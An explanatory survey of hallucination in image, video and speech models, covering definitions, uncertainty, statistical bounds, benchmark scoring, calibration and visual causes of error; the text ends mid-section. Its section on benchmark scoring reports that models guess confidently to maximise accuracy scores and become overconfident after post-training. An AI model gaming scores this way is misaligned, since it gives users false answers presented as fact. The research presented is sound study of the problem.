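# Hallucination and uncertainty in multimodal generative models: causes, measurement, mitigation, and legal and safety risks

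## What is a hallucination in a model that handles images, sound and text?

Multimodal generative models take in or produce images, video or sound as well as text. People use them to caption photographs, transcribe conversations, read medical scans and make pictures from written descriptions. Researchers call a model's output a hallucination when it is false but seems correct.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models routinely describe images nobody sent. They call such a description a mirage. When they asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose absent medical images, including skin photographs, melanoma was one of the common answers. They warn that if someone asks a chatbot about a photograph of a mole and the upload fails, the chatbot may still describe a lesion and suggest melanoma. The user would not be able to tell from the wording that the photograph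 never arrived.

### How the systems produce their output

The chatbot in this example is a vision-language model, which usually has three parts. The first is an image encoder. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes an encoder that cuts the picture into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list using all the others, so that the numbers for one patch of skin also include information about the patches around it. Engineers call the resulting lists visual tokens.

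The second part, a connector, converts the visual tokens into the numerical format that a language model uses for words (*Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, 2026). Developers often start with an existing encoder and language model, and at first train only the connector, using captioned pictures from the web. A later round of training teaches the assembled system to follow instructions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe this procedure in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* and note that such picture data are far scarcer than the text used to train the language model.

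The language model is the third part, and it writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In symbols, the probability of an answer made of tokens t₁, t₂, … tₙ is

P(t₁ | image, question) × P(t₂ | t₁, image, question) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁, image, question).

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a stop token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that training fits these probabilities to a body of text, and that no term in the training objective refers to the world. A highly probable sentence is therefore typical of that text, but it may be false. If the photograph is missing, the model calculates the probabilities without it and can still produce a fluent description of a mole.

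Speech-to-text models are built similarly. In Whisper, OpenAI's widely used transcription model, an encoder turns the recording into numbers and a language model writes the transcript from them. When the sound is weak or absent, the language model relies mainly on patterns it learned from text, according to Zolkepli (2026) in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*. The vocabulary has no token for silence, so the model can only handle an empty recording correctly by stopping before the first word. Whisper large-v3 often fails to do this. In Zolkepli's tests, it produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of bare room tone and 97% of 600 clips of music.

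Image generators work in the other direction, from text to picture, and most use a method called diffusion. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how developers add noise to real images until only noise remains, and train a network to predict that noise so that it can later remove it. When a user enters a prompt, a text encoder turns it into numbers. The network then starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit, guided at each step by those numbers. According to *LatentStore* (2026), current systems take 20 to 50 such steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. No step compares the finished picture with the prompt. Since every pixel needs a value, the model also has to fill in whatever the prompt left open.

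### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is output presented as fact that the input does not support, or that is false about the world. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, use nearly the same definition for systems that describe images and for systems that make them. The definition covers two kinds of error. A faithfulness error contradicts or adds to the image, recording or text the model received. A factual error is false about the world, whatever the input shows. A caption that correctly names the Louvre but places it in Lyon contains only a factual error. Some errors are of both kinds. Chen and colleagues class a caption that calls the Louvre the Egyptian pyramids as a factual error because it gets the look of a landmark wrong, but the photograph also contradicts that caption.

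An error must also be "presented as fact" to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that a wrong answer that openly expresses doubt should not count, since it gives the reader a reason to check. They studied text-only models, but the same argument applies to images. Only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited define the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, but only four said their own work had done so.

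*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test of faithfulness across images, video and sound. It breaks the text into single claims and counts the output as hallucinated if even one claim has no basis in the input. Read literally, this means a caption would count as hallucinated if it added that the Louvre is in Paris, which is true but not shown in the image. Even with a written definition, people do not always agree on what an input supports. Yang and colleagues discarded about 24% of their initial samples because their three trained annotators disagreed.

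Faithfulness errors can be grouped by what the output gets wrong. A caption may name the wrong object, as in an example from Chen and colleagues where it mentions peaches but the photograph shows apples. It may give the wrong attribute, as in an example from Bai and colleagues where it describes "pink blossoms" but the blossoms are another colour. It may describe the wrong relation, as in another of their examples, where it says people are "standing around her, watching" but the people in the picture are arranged differently. It may also give the wrong count, such as three cups on a table that has two. Chen and colleagues classify miscounts as object errors, while Bai and colleagues classify them as attribute errors, so rates of "attribute hallucination" from different studies may not be comparable.

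In video, models can also hallucinate events. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test clip in which someone shoots a watermelon and it stays whole, but a model may report that it breaks. The paper separates such fabrications, where the footage contains nothing like the reported event, from distortions, where the event occurs but the model gets its order, length or number of repetitions wrong. Reporting that a person stands up is a distortion if the person sits down, and a fabrication if the person never moves. Sound can also prompt fabrication. In an example from *MAD* (2026), a video shows a dog running while sheep bleat nearby, and a model answers yes when asked whether it saw any sheep.

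A speech recognition model hallucinates when it transcribes words nobody spoke. In Zolkepli's example, Whisper transcribes background music as "thank you for watching". An image generator hallucinates when its picture doesn't match the prompt. In an example from Chen and colleagues' survey, a request for an oval clock produces a triangular one.

Omissions are hard to classify in this scheme. A caption that leaves out a visible object does not match the picture, but it contains no false statement. Bai and colleagues report that research has concentrated on false additions, partly because human judges notice omissions less. That tendency comes from captioning, and a reader of a medical note could well be more concerned about omissions.

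### Recognition mistakes, lies and deepfakes

A speech recogniser that writes "fifteen" for "fifty" has made an ordinary recognition mistake, because the two words sound alike. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) adopts a definition that reserves "hallucination" for text with no link, in sound or meaning, to what the speaker said. Such links are hard to measure, so the researchers used recordings that contain no speech. The correct transcript of such a recording is empty, so any text the recogniser produces is hallucinated, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) also states.

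Research on images does not separate hallucination from other errors as clearly. We would say that a person who mistook apples for peaches had misidentified the fruit, not hallucinated, but the surveys count the same error by a model as a hallucination. For images, the difference between the two is probably one of degree, and depends on how much in the picture could have led to the wrong answer. The mole example is an extreme case of hallucination because there was no picture to misread.

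A lie requires an intent to deceive, and the mechanisms described above can produce a false sentence without one. When someone uses a deepfake (a realistic synthetic image, video or voice) to deceive, the intent belongs to the person who ordered it. A fake video of a politician may follow its prompt perfectly and so contain no faithfulness error. The US standards agency NIST accordingly treats deliberate disinformation as a separate risk in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). NIST also notes that users often want invention in images, video and sound. A dragon in a requested fantasy scene, for example, misleads nobody. The same generator becomes a source of hallucination when someone uses it to sharpen a blurred face and mistakes the added detail for a record of the person.

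### The dispute over the word

In psychology, a hallucination is an experience that resembles perception but has no outside stimulus. According to Chen and colleagues, computer vision researchers borrowed the term as a positive description of methods that add plausible detail to low-resolution images, and it only later came to mean an error.

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Osler (2025) reviews several objections to the current use of the word "hallucination". Critics argue that generative models do not perceive anything, so they cannot perceive falsely, and that the word encourages people to imagine a mind. An article from United Nations University adds the political objection that the metaphor shifts blame from developers to the software by presenting a predictable design failure as a human quirk.

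The alternatives to "hallucination" also have problems. NIST uses "confabulation" and mentions the objection that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to machines. But "confabulation" is also a clinical term, for the false accounts some patients give to fill gaps in memory. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hicks, Humphries and Slater call the output "bullshit" because the system produces it without regard to truth. Osler cites Gunkel and Coghlan, who reply that this term also describes a machine in human terms. In a survey of researchers cited by Kim and colleagues, about 40% preferred "fabrication". No alternative has replaced "hallucination", and the choice of word matters less than whether researchers state which errors they count.

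### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model may have poor grounds for an answer because the photograph is blurred, the recording is noisy, or the question fits several things in the picture. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty, which comes from the input, aleatoric. The other kind is epistemic uncertainty, which *FUSE* (2026) traces, in vision-language models, to weak knowledge or to material unlike the training data. A sharp photograph of a rare skin disease that hardly occurs in the training data would cause epistemic uncertainty.

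*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a fair coin. More training cannot improve on a 50% forecast of heads, whereas more data can supply missing knowledge. A blurred photograph of a mole is slightly different from the coin, because further training will not recover the lost detail but a second photograph might. It is therefore useful to ask for a better input when the input is poor or missing, and to consult another source when the model lacks knowledge.

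Kim and colleagues offer a practical test for the second case, though so far only for text questions. They ask the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording brings out the correct answer, the model had the knowledge but applied it inconsistently. They call this a semantic illusion, after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. If every wording brings out a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation, a much narrower use of the word than NIST's. This second label is always provisional, because another wording might still bring out the correct answer.

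Fluent output reveals neither kind of uncertainty. The probabilities of the possible tokens may be lopsided or almost even, but the user sees only the chosen token in a grammatical sentence. Asking the same question again does not reliably reveal the uncertainty either. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ambiguous picture of a bag that a model labels "pouch". Repeated sampling returned "pouch" every time, which looks like certainty. When the researchers altered the image slightly, the answers split between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket", revealing uncertainty that repeated sampling on the original image had missed.

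### From a wrong output to harm

In the mole example, the model gives a false description with no warning that it might be wrong. The user believes it and acts on it, perhaps by booking an urgent appointment. If the model had instead described a harmless mole, the user might have put off seeing a doctor about a real cancer. NIST also describes people believing false content, often because of its confident tone, and then acting on it or passing it on. In its example, a false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

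Harm occurs only if nothing interrupts this sequence. The app can report the failed upload before the model writes anything, or the model can output a request for the missing photograph. If neither happens, a doctor who examines the skin can still catch the error, provided the user sees one.

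## Why do generative models guess instead of admitting doubt?

A chatbot could ask for a photograph it hasn't received or say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but models often give a specific answer instead. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and several co-authors offer a statistical explanation that attributes these answers to what models learn from text and how developers score them afterwards. The explanation concerns text models, which answer from what they learned in training, and only part of it applies to images and sound.

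### Facts that appear only once

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, on a huge body of text, and it produces a base model. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) asked how often a base model should be expected to produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. One of their examples is a post saying that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write such posts, so a model that predicts text well must give them some probability. But no rule separates the true ones from the false ones, and a new one that the model makes up will almost certainly be false.

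Kalai and Vempala's result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability occur about that often in real text.

They then needed an estimate of how much real text states facts that the training data lack, and used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data estimates the share of future text that states new facts. A calibrated model gives new statements about as much probability as real text does, and most of the new statements it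 could make are false. This gives the bound

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once − miscalibration − two small terms.

One small term shrinks as the ratio of false candidates to true ones grows, and the other shrinks as the training data grow. If half of all lunch posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should get about half of the lunch posts it generates wrong.

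Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this with very simple models that learn which word follows which. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts and varied the share that appeared exactly once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows the rate to be lower than the share because miscalibration also rose. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models overconfident about those facts and cut hallucination by up to 40%. This also fits the bound, since the models hallucinated less by becoming less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal. Word-pair models are much simpler than a commercial chatbot, although the study also included fine-tuned language models.

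### Is this output valid?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to errors of every kind. They compared writing an answer with the easier task of judging one. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from real text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we label a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The paper proves that

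err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid outputs and |E| the number of plausible errors. The threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all outputs above the threshold and the probability that those same outputs have in real text.

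The proof has two cases, one for each kind of labelling mistake. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if the model labels it "valid", the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the model labels true statements "error", real text contains statements to which the model gives very little probability. When δ is small, the model produces low-probability outputs about as often as real text contains them. Few of these outputs can be valid and the rest are errors, because there are only |V| valid outputs and each of those with low probability has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

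Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, the model could fit its training text better by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down, and training finds such easy improvements.

Birthdays show what the bound means in practice. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern helps a model that has never seen the date. For facts of this kind the paper proves a more specific bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

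err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and s is the fraction of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. Take s = 20%, 100 million examples and δ = 0. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, so the base model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues leave out the small terms and give the figure as 20%. Capital cities appear in the data many times, so for them s is close to zero and the bound sets no minimum.

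A base model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to every question about a birthday. But that answer is rare in real text, so the model would have a large δ and fit its training text badly.

Models hallucinate about more than one-off facts. They are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most publications appear in many places online. Kalai and colleagues also discuss models that are poorly suited to a task and falsehoods that models learn from their training text.

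### How tests reward guessing

Post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and give useful answers, reduces hallucination but does not end it. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks are scored. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question with four options, a blind guess therefore scores 0.25 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that in open-ended questions, guessing raises the expected score only if the model has at least some information about the answer. Of ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

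*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect by testing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess whenever they were unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the first comparison because it abstained rather than because it had learned less.

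The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

At confidence threshold t, a model with probability p of being correct should answer when its expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The model should answer if it has an 80% chance of being correct, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. Ordinary scoring corresponds to t =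 0, where any chance of being right justifies an answer.

Exams have used such penalties for decades, and hallucination researchers have used them too. Kalai and colleagues add that questions should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it, and that mainstream benchmarks should do this. In February 2026 they tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's normal answers with those of a cautious version, which answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the cautious version of GPT-5 had lower accuracy (42%, down from 49%), even though it cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the cautious version did better for all four models. This was true even with a penalty of zero, where it picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

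The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the extra check, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

It is harder to establish how much benchmark scores cause the guessing. Models respond to such incentives in training. For example, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports fewer wrong answers after rewarding "I don't know". But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy, so accuracy cannot be the only thing guiding a developer's choices.

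### Changes in scoring in 2026

Kalai and colleagues cite one laboratory's change in scoring, the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error. By the rule above, answering then raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds 50%. They consider this threshold better than zero, but too low or too high for many uses, since a wrong guess about a lift's weight limit does more harm than one about an acronym.

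Some benchmarks report errors separately from accuracy. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 reached a record 57% accuracy on the AA-Omniscience test, with a hallucination rate of 86%. Since these figures add up to more than 100%, the hallucination rate presumably covers only the questions the model did not get right. If so, the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. However, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) describes scoring both errors and abstentions as zero as still the norm.

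### Confidence after post-training

Post-training also changes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 70% of the answers were "Paris", confidence was 70%. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, but instruction-tuned versions were not reliably calibrated. The researchers argue that pretraining corrects gaps between confidence and accuracy because a base model that was 70% confident but 60% accurate could improve its predictions by lowering its confidence. Reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, does not apply the same correction.

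*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Answers were sorted into ten groups by confidence, and the gaps were averaged with larger groups given more weight. The average gap was 0.17 for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.03 when the base model rated the same answers. Confidence stated in words did no better, with a gap of 0.18. In Olmo2, whose developers publish versions from several training stages, every kind of post-training tested made calibration worse. These are small open models, and even base models are not always well calibrated. On the Natural Questions dataset, the Llama base model's gap was 0.25, against 0.45 after post-training.

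Researchers disagree about the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a study that identifies instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes, while Tan and colleagues list biased rewards and the loss of earlier learning among the possible causes. The conversational format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

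These studies compare confidence with accuracy, whereas δ compares a model's output with its training text. A model that answers "I don't know" to every birthday question has a large δ but misleads nobody, so a rise in δ after post-training can be an improvement. A model whose confidence exceeds its accuracy, however, gives users a reason to trust wrong answers.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

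Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers only calibrated models, though the paper's title suggests that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is of little use as a chatbot. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise states that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

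The proofs also assume that the training text contains no errors and that each arbitrary fact can be written in only one way. These assumptions do little to weaken the argument, because dropping either should raise the error rate. A more serious limitation is that the framework classifies every response as correct, wrong or abstaining, with no category for a partly correct biography or a hedged answer such as "probably in autumn". Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers.

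Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is inevitable after all. Their first proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the truth so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. The proof doesn't show how often a model errs on questions that people ask, and "I don't know" also counts as an error, because it differs from the defined truth. Another proof relies on the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. This proof covers only models that answer yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues mention refusal, but treat it as a sign of incompleteness. Both sides can accept that no model answers everything correctly, but they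 differ on whether declining to answer counts as a failure. Declining is not a hallucination, because it presents nothing false as fact.

### When the answer is in the image or recording

The argument about one-off facts applies when an image model has to add knowledge from memory, such as when it recognises a building in a photograph but names the wrong architect. The argument does not explain why a model reports three cups when the photograph shows two. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for errors about a document the user has supplied, since a system could check its output against the document and discard what does not match. They were writing about text, and with a photograph the check works only if the system reads the picture correctly, which a blurred image may prevent. A missing photograph should be the easiest case, because any description of it is unsupported.

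The more general bound still holds, since its proof does not depend on whether the input is text or an image. If a model cannot tell a valid caption from an invalid one, it will generate invalid captions. Kalai and colleagues give a text example in which the answer is in the input. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts correctly. Visual tokens could similarly hide small details of a picture.

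The scoring argument applies almost unchanged to image tests. If an X-ray fails to load, a guess on a four-option question still earns 0.25 points on average, while a request for the X-ray earns nothing. Speech recognition tests differ if they include silent clips, because they then reward a model for writing nothing.

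## Why do images, video and sound add errors of their own?

A vision-language model may mention a kettle when it captions a photograph of a kitchen that shows a toaster and a bowl but no kettle. The mistake may start in the encoder, the connector, the language model or the training captions. Some of the evidence for these explanations is causal, meaning that researchers changed one thing and the errors changed with it. The rest is correlational, so a third factor could explain both the errors and the feature that occurred with them.

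### Detail lost before the language model

If an encoder produces nearly the same numbers for a white bowl and a white kettle, the language model cannot tell them apart. The evidence that this causes errors is mostly indirect. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that link perception errors to weaknesses in CLIP, a widely used encoder. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests fine detail by asking models to count many objects of one kind, such as 18 cranes in a photograph. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-27B answered 69% of these questions correctly. But a wrong count can also come from the language model, so the test doesn't isolate the encoder. *Lost in Embeddings* also cites a study that found models still held the information needed to classify an image. A model may therefore name an object wrongly even when its encoder has preserved the relevant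 detail.

Li and colleagues ran their own experiments on the next component, the connector. For each image, they listed the images with the most similar encoder outputs, then made the same list from the connector outputs. About half of the images on the list were different in two open models, LLaVA and Idefics2, compared with nearly 90% in Qwen2.5-VL.

The list can change without information being lost. The researchers also used both kinds of output to search for photographs of the same bird species. With LLaVA, the success rate within the first five results fell from 22% before the connector to 17% after it. With Qwen2.5-VL, it rose from 12% to 26%, perhaps because its developers kept training the encoder along with the rest of the model.

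In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a separate network to recover the encoder's output from the connector's, and noted which squares of the picture it recovered badly. When asked for the fifth number in one photograph, LLaVA answered "18" instead of 8, and some of the worst-recovered squares lay on the 8. LLaVA and Idefics2 gave more wrong answers when the squares relevant to a question were recovered badly, but there was no clear link for Qwen2.5-VL. This evidence is correlational, and Li and colleagues concede that the recovery network may have failed to extract information that was still in the connector's output.

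### What captions teach

A photograph on the web might carry the caption "Waiting for the kettle to boil" although the kettle is outside the frame. Training on this pair makes a model more likely to output "kettle" for a picture without one. Zhou and colleagues list noisy captions among the causes of hallucination, but they cite earlier research for this and do not vary the captions in their own experiments. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with such captions and one without.

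Better evidence links hallucination to things that captions often mention together. Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, asked models about absent objects and sounds that usually accompany something present, such as a phone when the video shows a person. They scored each pair by how often captions mention both. Across three open models, pairs that drew hallucinated answers tended to have higher scores. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not change what the models had learned.

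Zhou and colleagues instead edited real photographs of objects that commonly appear together, erasing one of them, such as the wheels of a skateboard. Qwen3.5-27B answered 48% of the questions about erased objects correctly, and the best score without step-by-step prompting was 64.5%. Some questions were deliberately misleading. For example, one asked what the wheels were made of and offered "There are no wheels" as the last option. The results show that models report objects without visual support. They do not establish that captions are the cause, because the researchers had no rare pairs for comparison.

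### How the model chooses "kettle"

A language prior is the set of probabilities a model assigns to possible next words based on text patterns, without using the image. Suppose the caption so far reads "On the worktop are a toaster and a", and only three words can follow. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next word | Text alone | With weak evidence from the image | With strong evidence from the image |
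|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 60% | 48% | 18% |
| bowl | 25% | 40% | 77% |
| plant | 15% | 12% | 5% |

In this example, weak evidence doubles the weight of "bowl", from 25 to 50. The weights then total 60 + 50 + 15 = 125, and "kettle" has a probability of 60/125, or 48%. If the software picks the most probable word, it still writes "kettle", even though the image made "bowl" more likely. Strong evidence multiplies the weight of "bowl" by ten, which is enough to make the software write "bowl" instead.

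A real model does not multiply two neat columns, but researchers can partly separate the influence of text and image. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, did this inside attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the calculation of the next one. Each head's output is the sum of a part from the image tokens and a part from the text tokens. One can switch off either part and see how the score of a word changes:

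- image effect = score with both parts on − score with the image part off
- text effect = score with both parts on − score with the text part off

A negative image effect and a positive text effect for "kettle" would mean that the image part lowers the word's score while the text part raises it. Cheng and colleagues consider this pattern the hallmark of a hallucination driven by language priors. They estimated the effects with a faster approximation and weakened the text part in the heads where the two effects conflicted. Hallucinations then fell on five benchmarks.

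This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the causes, since the picture and the question stayed the same and only the internal calculation changed. However, the separation between image and text is imperfect, because after the first layer of the network, the numbers for text tokens already include information from the image.

Leng and colleagues tested language priors by changing the input to models. They used a video of "finger skateboarding", in which someone wears tiny shoes on their fingers. When asked whether the video showed shoes worn on feet, models answered yes, and blurring the video made this wrong answer more probable. This is causal evidence, but from a single clip. Models built on larger language models made fewer errors of this type. The video model PLLaVA correctly rejected 52% of false but typical statements with a language model of 7 billion parameters (adjustable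 numbers), and 74% with one of 34 billion. Its results on objects that often occur together hardly changed, at 93% and 94.5%. This suggests that the two kinds of error have partly different causes, although the two language models also came from different developers.

### Long answers and early mistakes

When a model generates a token, each attention head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the image tokens, the question and the answer so far. A longer answer has more text tokens, so the image's share of the weight may shrink.

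In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models they are based on. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five tests of perception. In the attention analysis, a reasoning model also gave less weight to the image, and less still when its reasoning grew longer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also reports more hallucination in reasoning models than in their base models.

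The link with attention is a correlation. Liu and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning directly, partly by shifting the model's internal activations towards those typical of long or short reasoning. Accuracy first rose with length and then fell, and the best length was shorter for perception than for mathematics. Length therefore affects accuracy, but fading attention may not be the reason. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attention head can give the image a large weight without much effect on the next word. The image's share of attention can also rise just because the weights on the text fall.

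Early mistakes in long answers can also lead to later ones. Once the caption contains "kettle", the model calculates the probability of every later word as if "kettle" belonged there. "Steaming" becomes more likely, and the caption may go on to describe someone making tea.

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, studied mainly one reasoning model, R1-Onevision-7B. Hallucination rates in its reasoning and its final answers had a correlation above 0.96. Of the attention the model gave to the image and its reasoning while answering, less than 4% went to the image. Hallucinations were also about five times as common in steps where the model made loose associations as in other steps. But a difficult picture could cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that errors spread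 from the reasoning to the answer.

In *MIRAGE*, Dong, Ni and colleagues (2025) took a sample of questions that models often got wrong, corrected the written reasoning by hand and asked the models to reconsider. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 12.1% to 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rose from 10.4% to 72.4%. This is causal evidence that earlier text affects the answer, although the corrected reasoning may also give away much of the solution.

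### Errors of reasoning

A model can misidentify what is in a picture, or identify it correctly and still draw a false conclusion. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) gives examples of both errors. Mistaking a ski pole for a fork is an error of perception, while a model that correctly recognises a keyboard but reports a laptop has inferred too much from what it saw.

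Dong and colleagues built the MIRAGE benchmark to measure reasoning errors. It is separate from the Stanford *Mirage* study by Asadi and colleagues, which concerns images that a model never received. From about 18,000 questions, Dong and colleagues kept those for which three open models described the picture accurately but often gave a wrong answer. The final set has 1,329 questions on subjects such as geometry, arithmetic and statistics. Another language model compared each answer's reasoning with a verified solution and labelled the errors. The table shows the share of questions with each type of error for three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

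| Error in the reasoning | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 78.9% | 64.7% | 47.7% |
| Factual | 60.1% | 45.7% | 33.7% |
| Fabrication | 38.1% | 25.5% | 16.5% |
| Spatial | 36.7% | 33.4% | 29.2% |

Fabrications fell by more than half from the smallest model to the largest, but spatial errors fell by only about a fifth. Dong and colleagues conclude that making models larger does little to improve spatial reasoning. But their screening may miss some perception errors, because an accurate general description can omit the angle or position the answer depends on. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1, answered 49.7% of questions correctly. Newer models have since been released, so the differences between types of error are likely to stay relevant longer than the scores.

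Step-by-step reasoning can reduce errors from one cause and increase errors from another. Zhou and colleagues edited photographs to give familiar objects strange properties, such as a squirrel with quills instead of fur. Prompting Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct to reason step by step raised its accuracy on these pictures from 55.4% to 63.4%, but lowered its accuracy on the counting questions from 66.9% to 58.3%. Written reasoning may help a model rely less on what an object usually looks like, but it cannot supply detail the model failed to extract from the picture. *MM-THEBench* (2026) similarly found that self-reflection made models more robust but introduced additional hallucinations.

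### Two ways to answer without the picture

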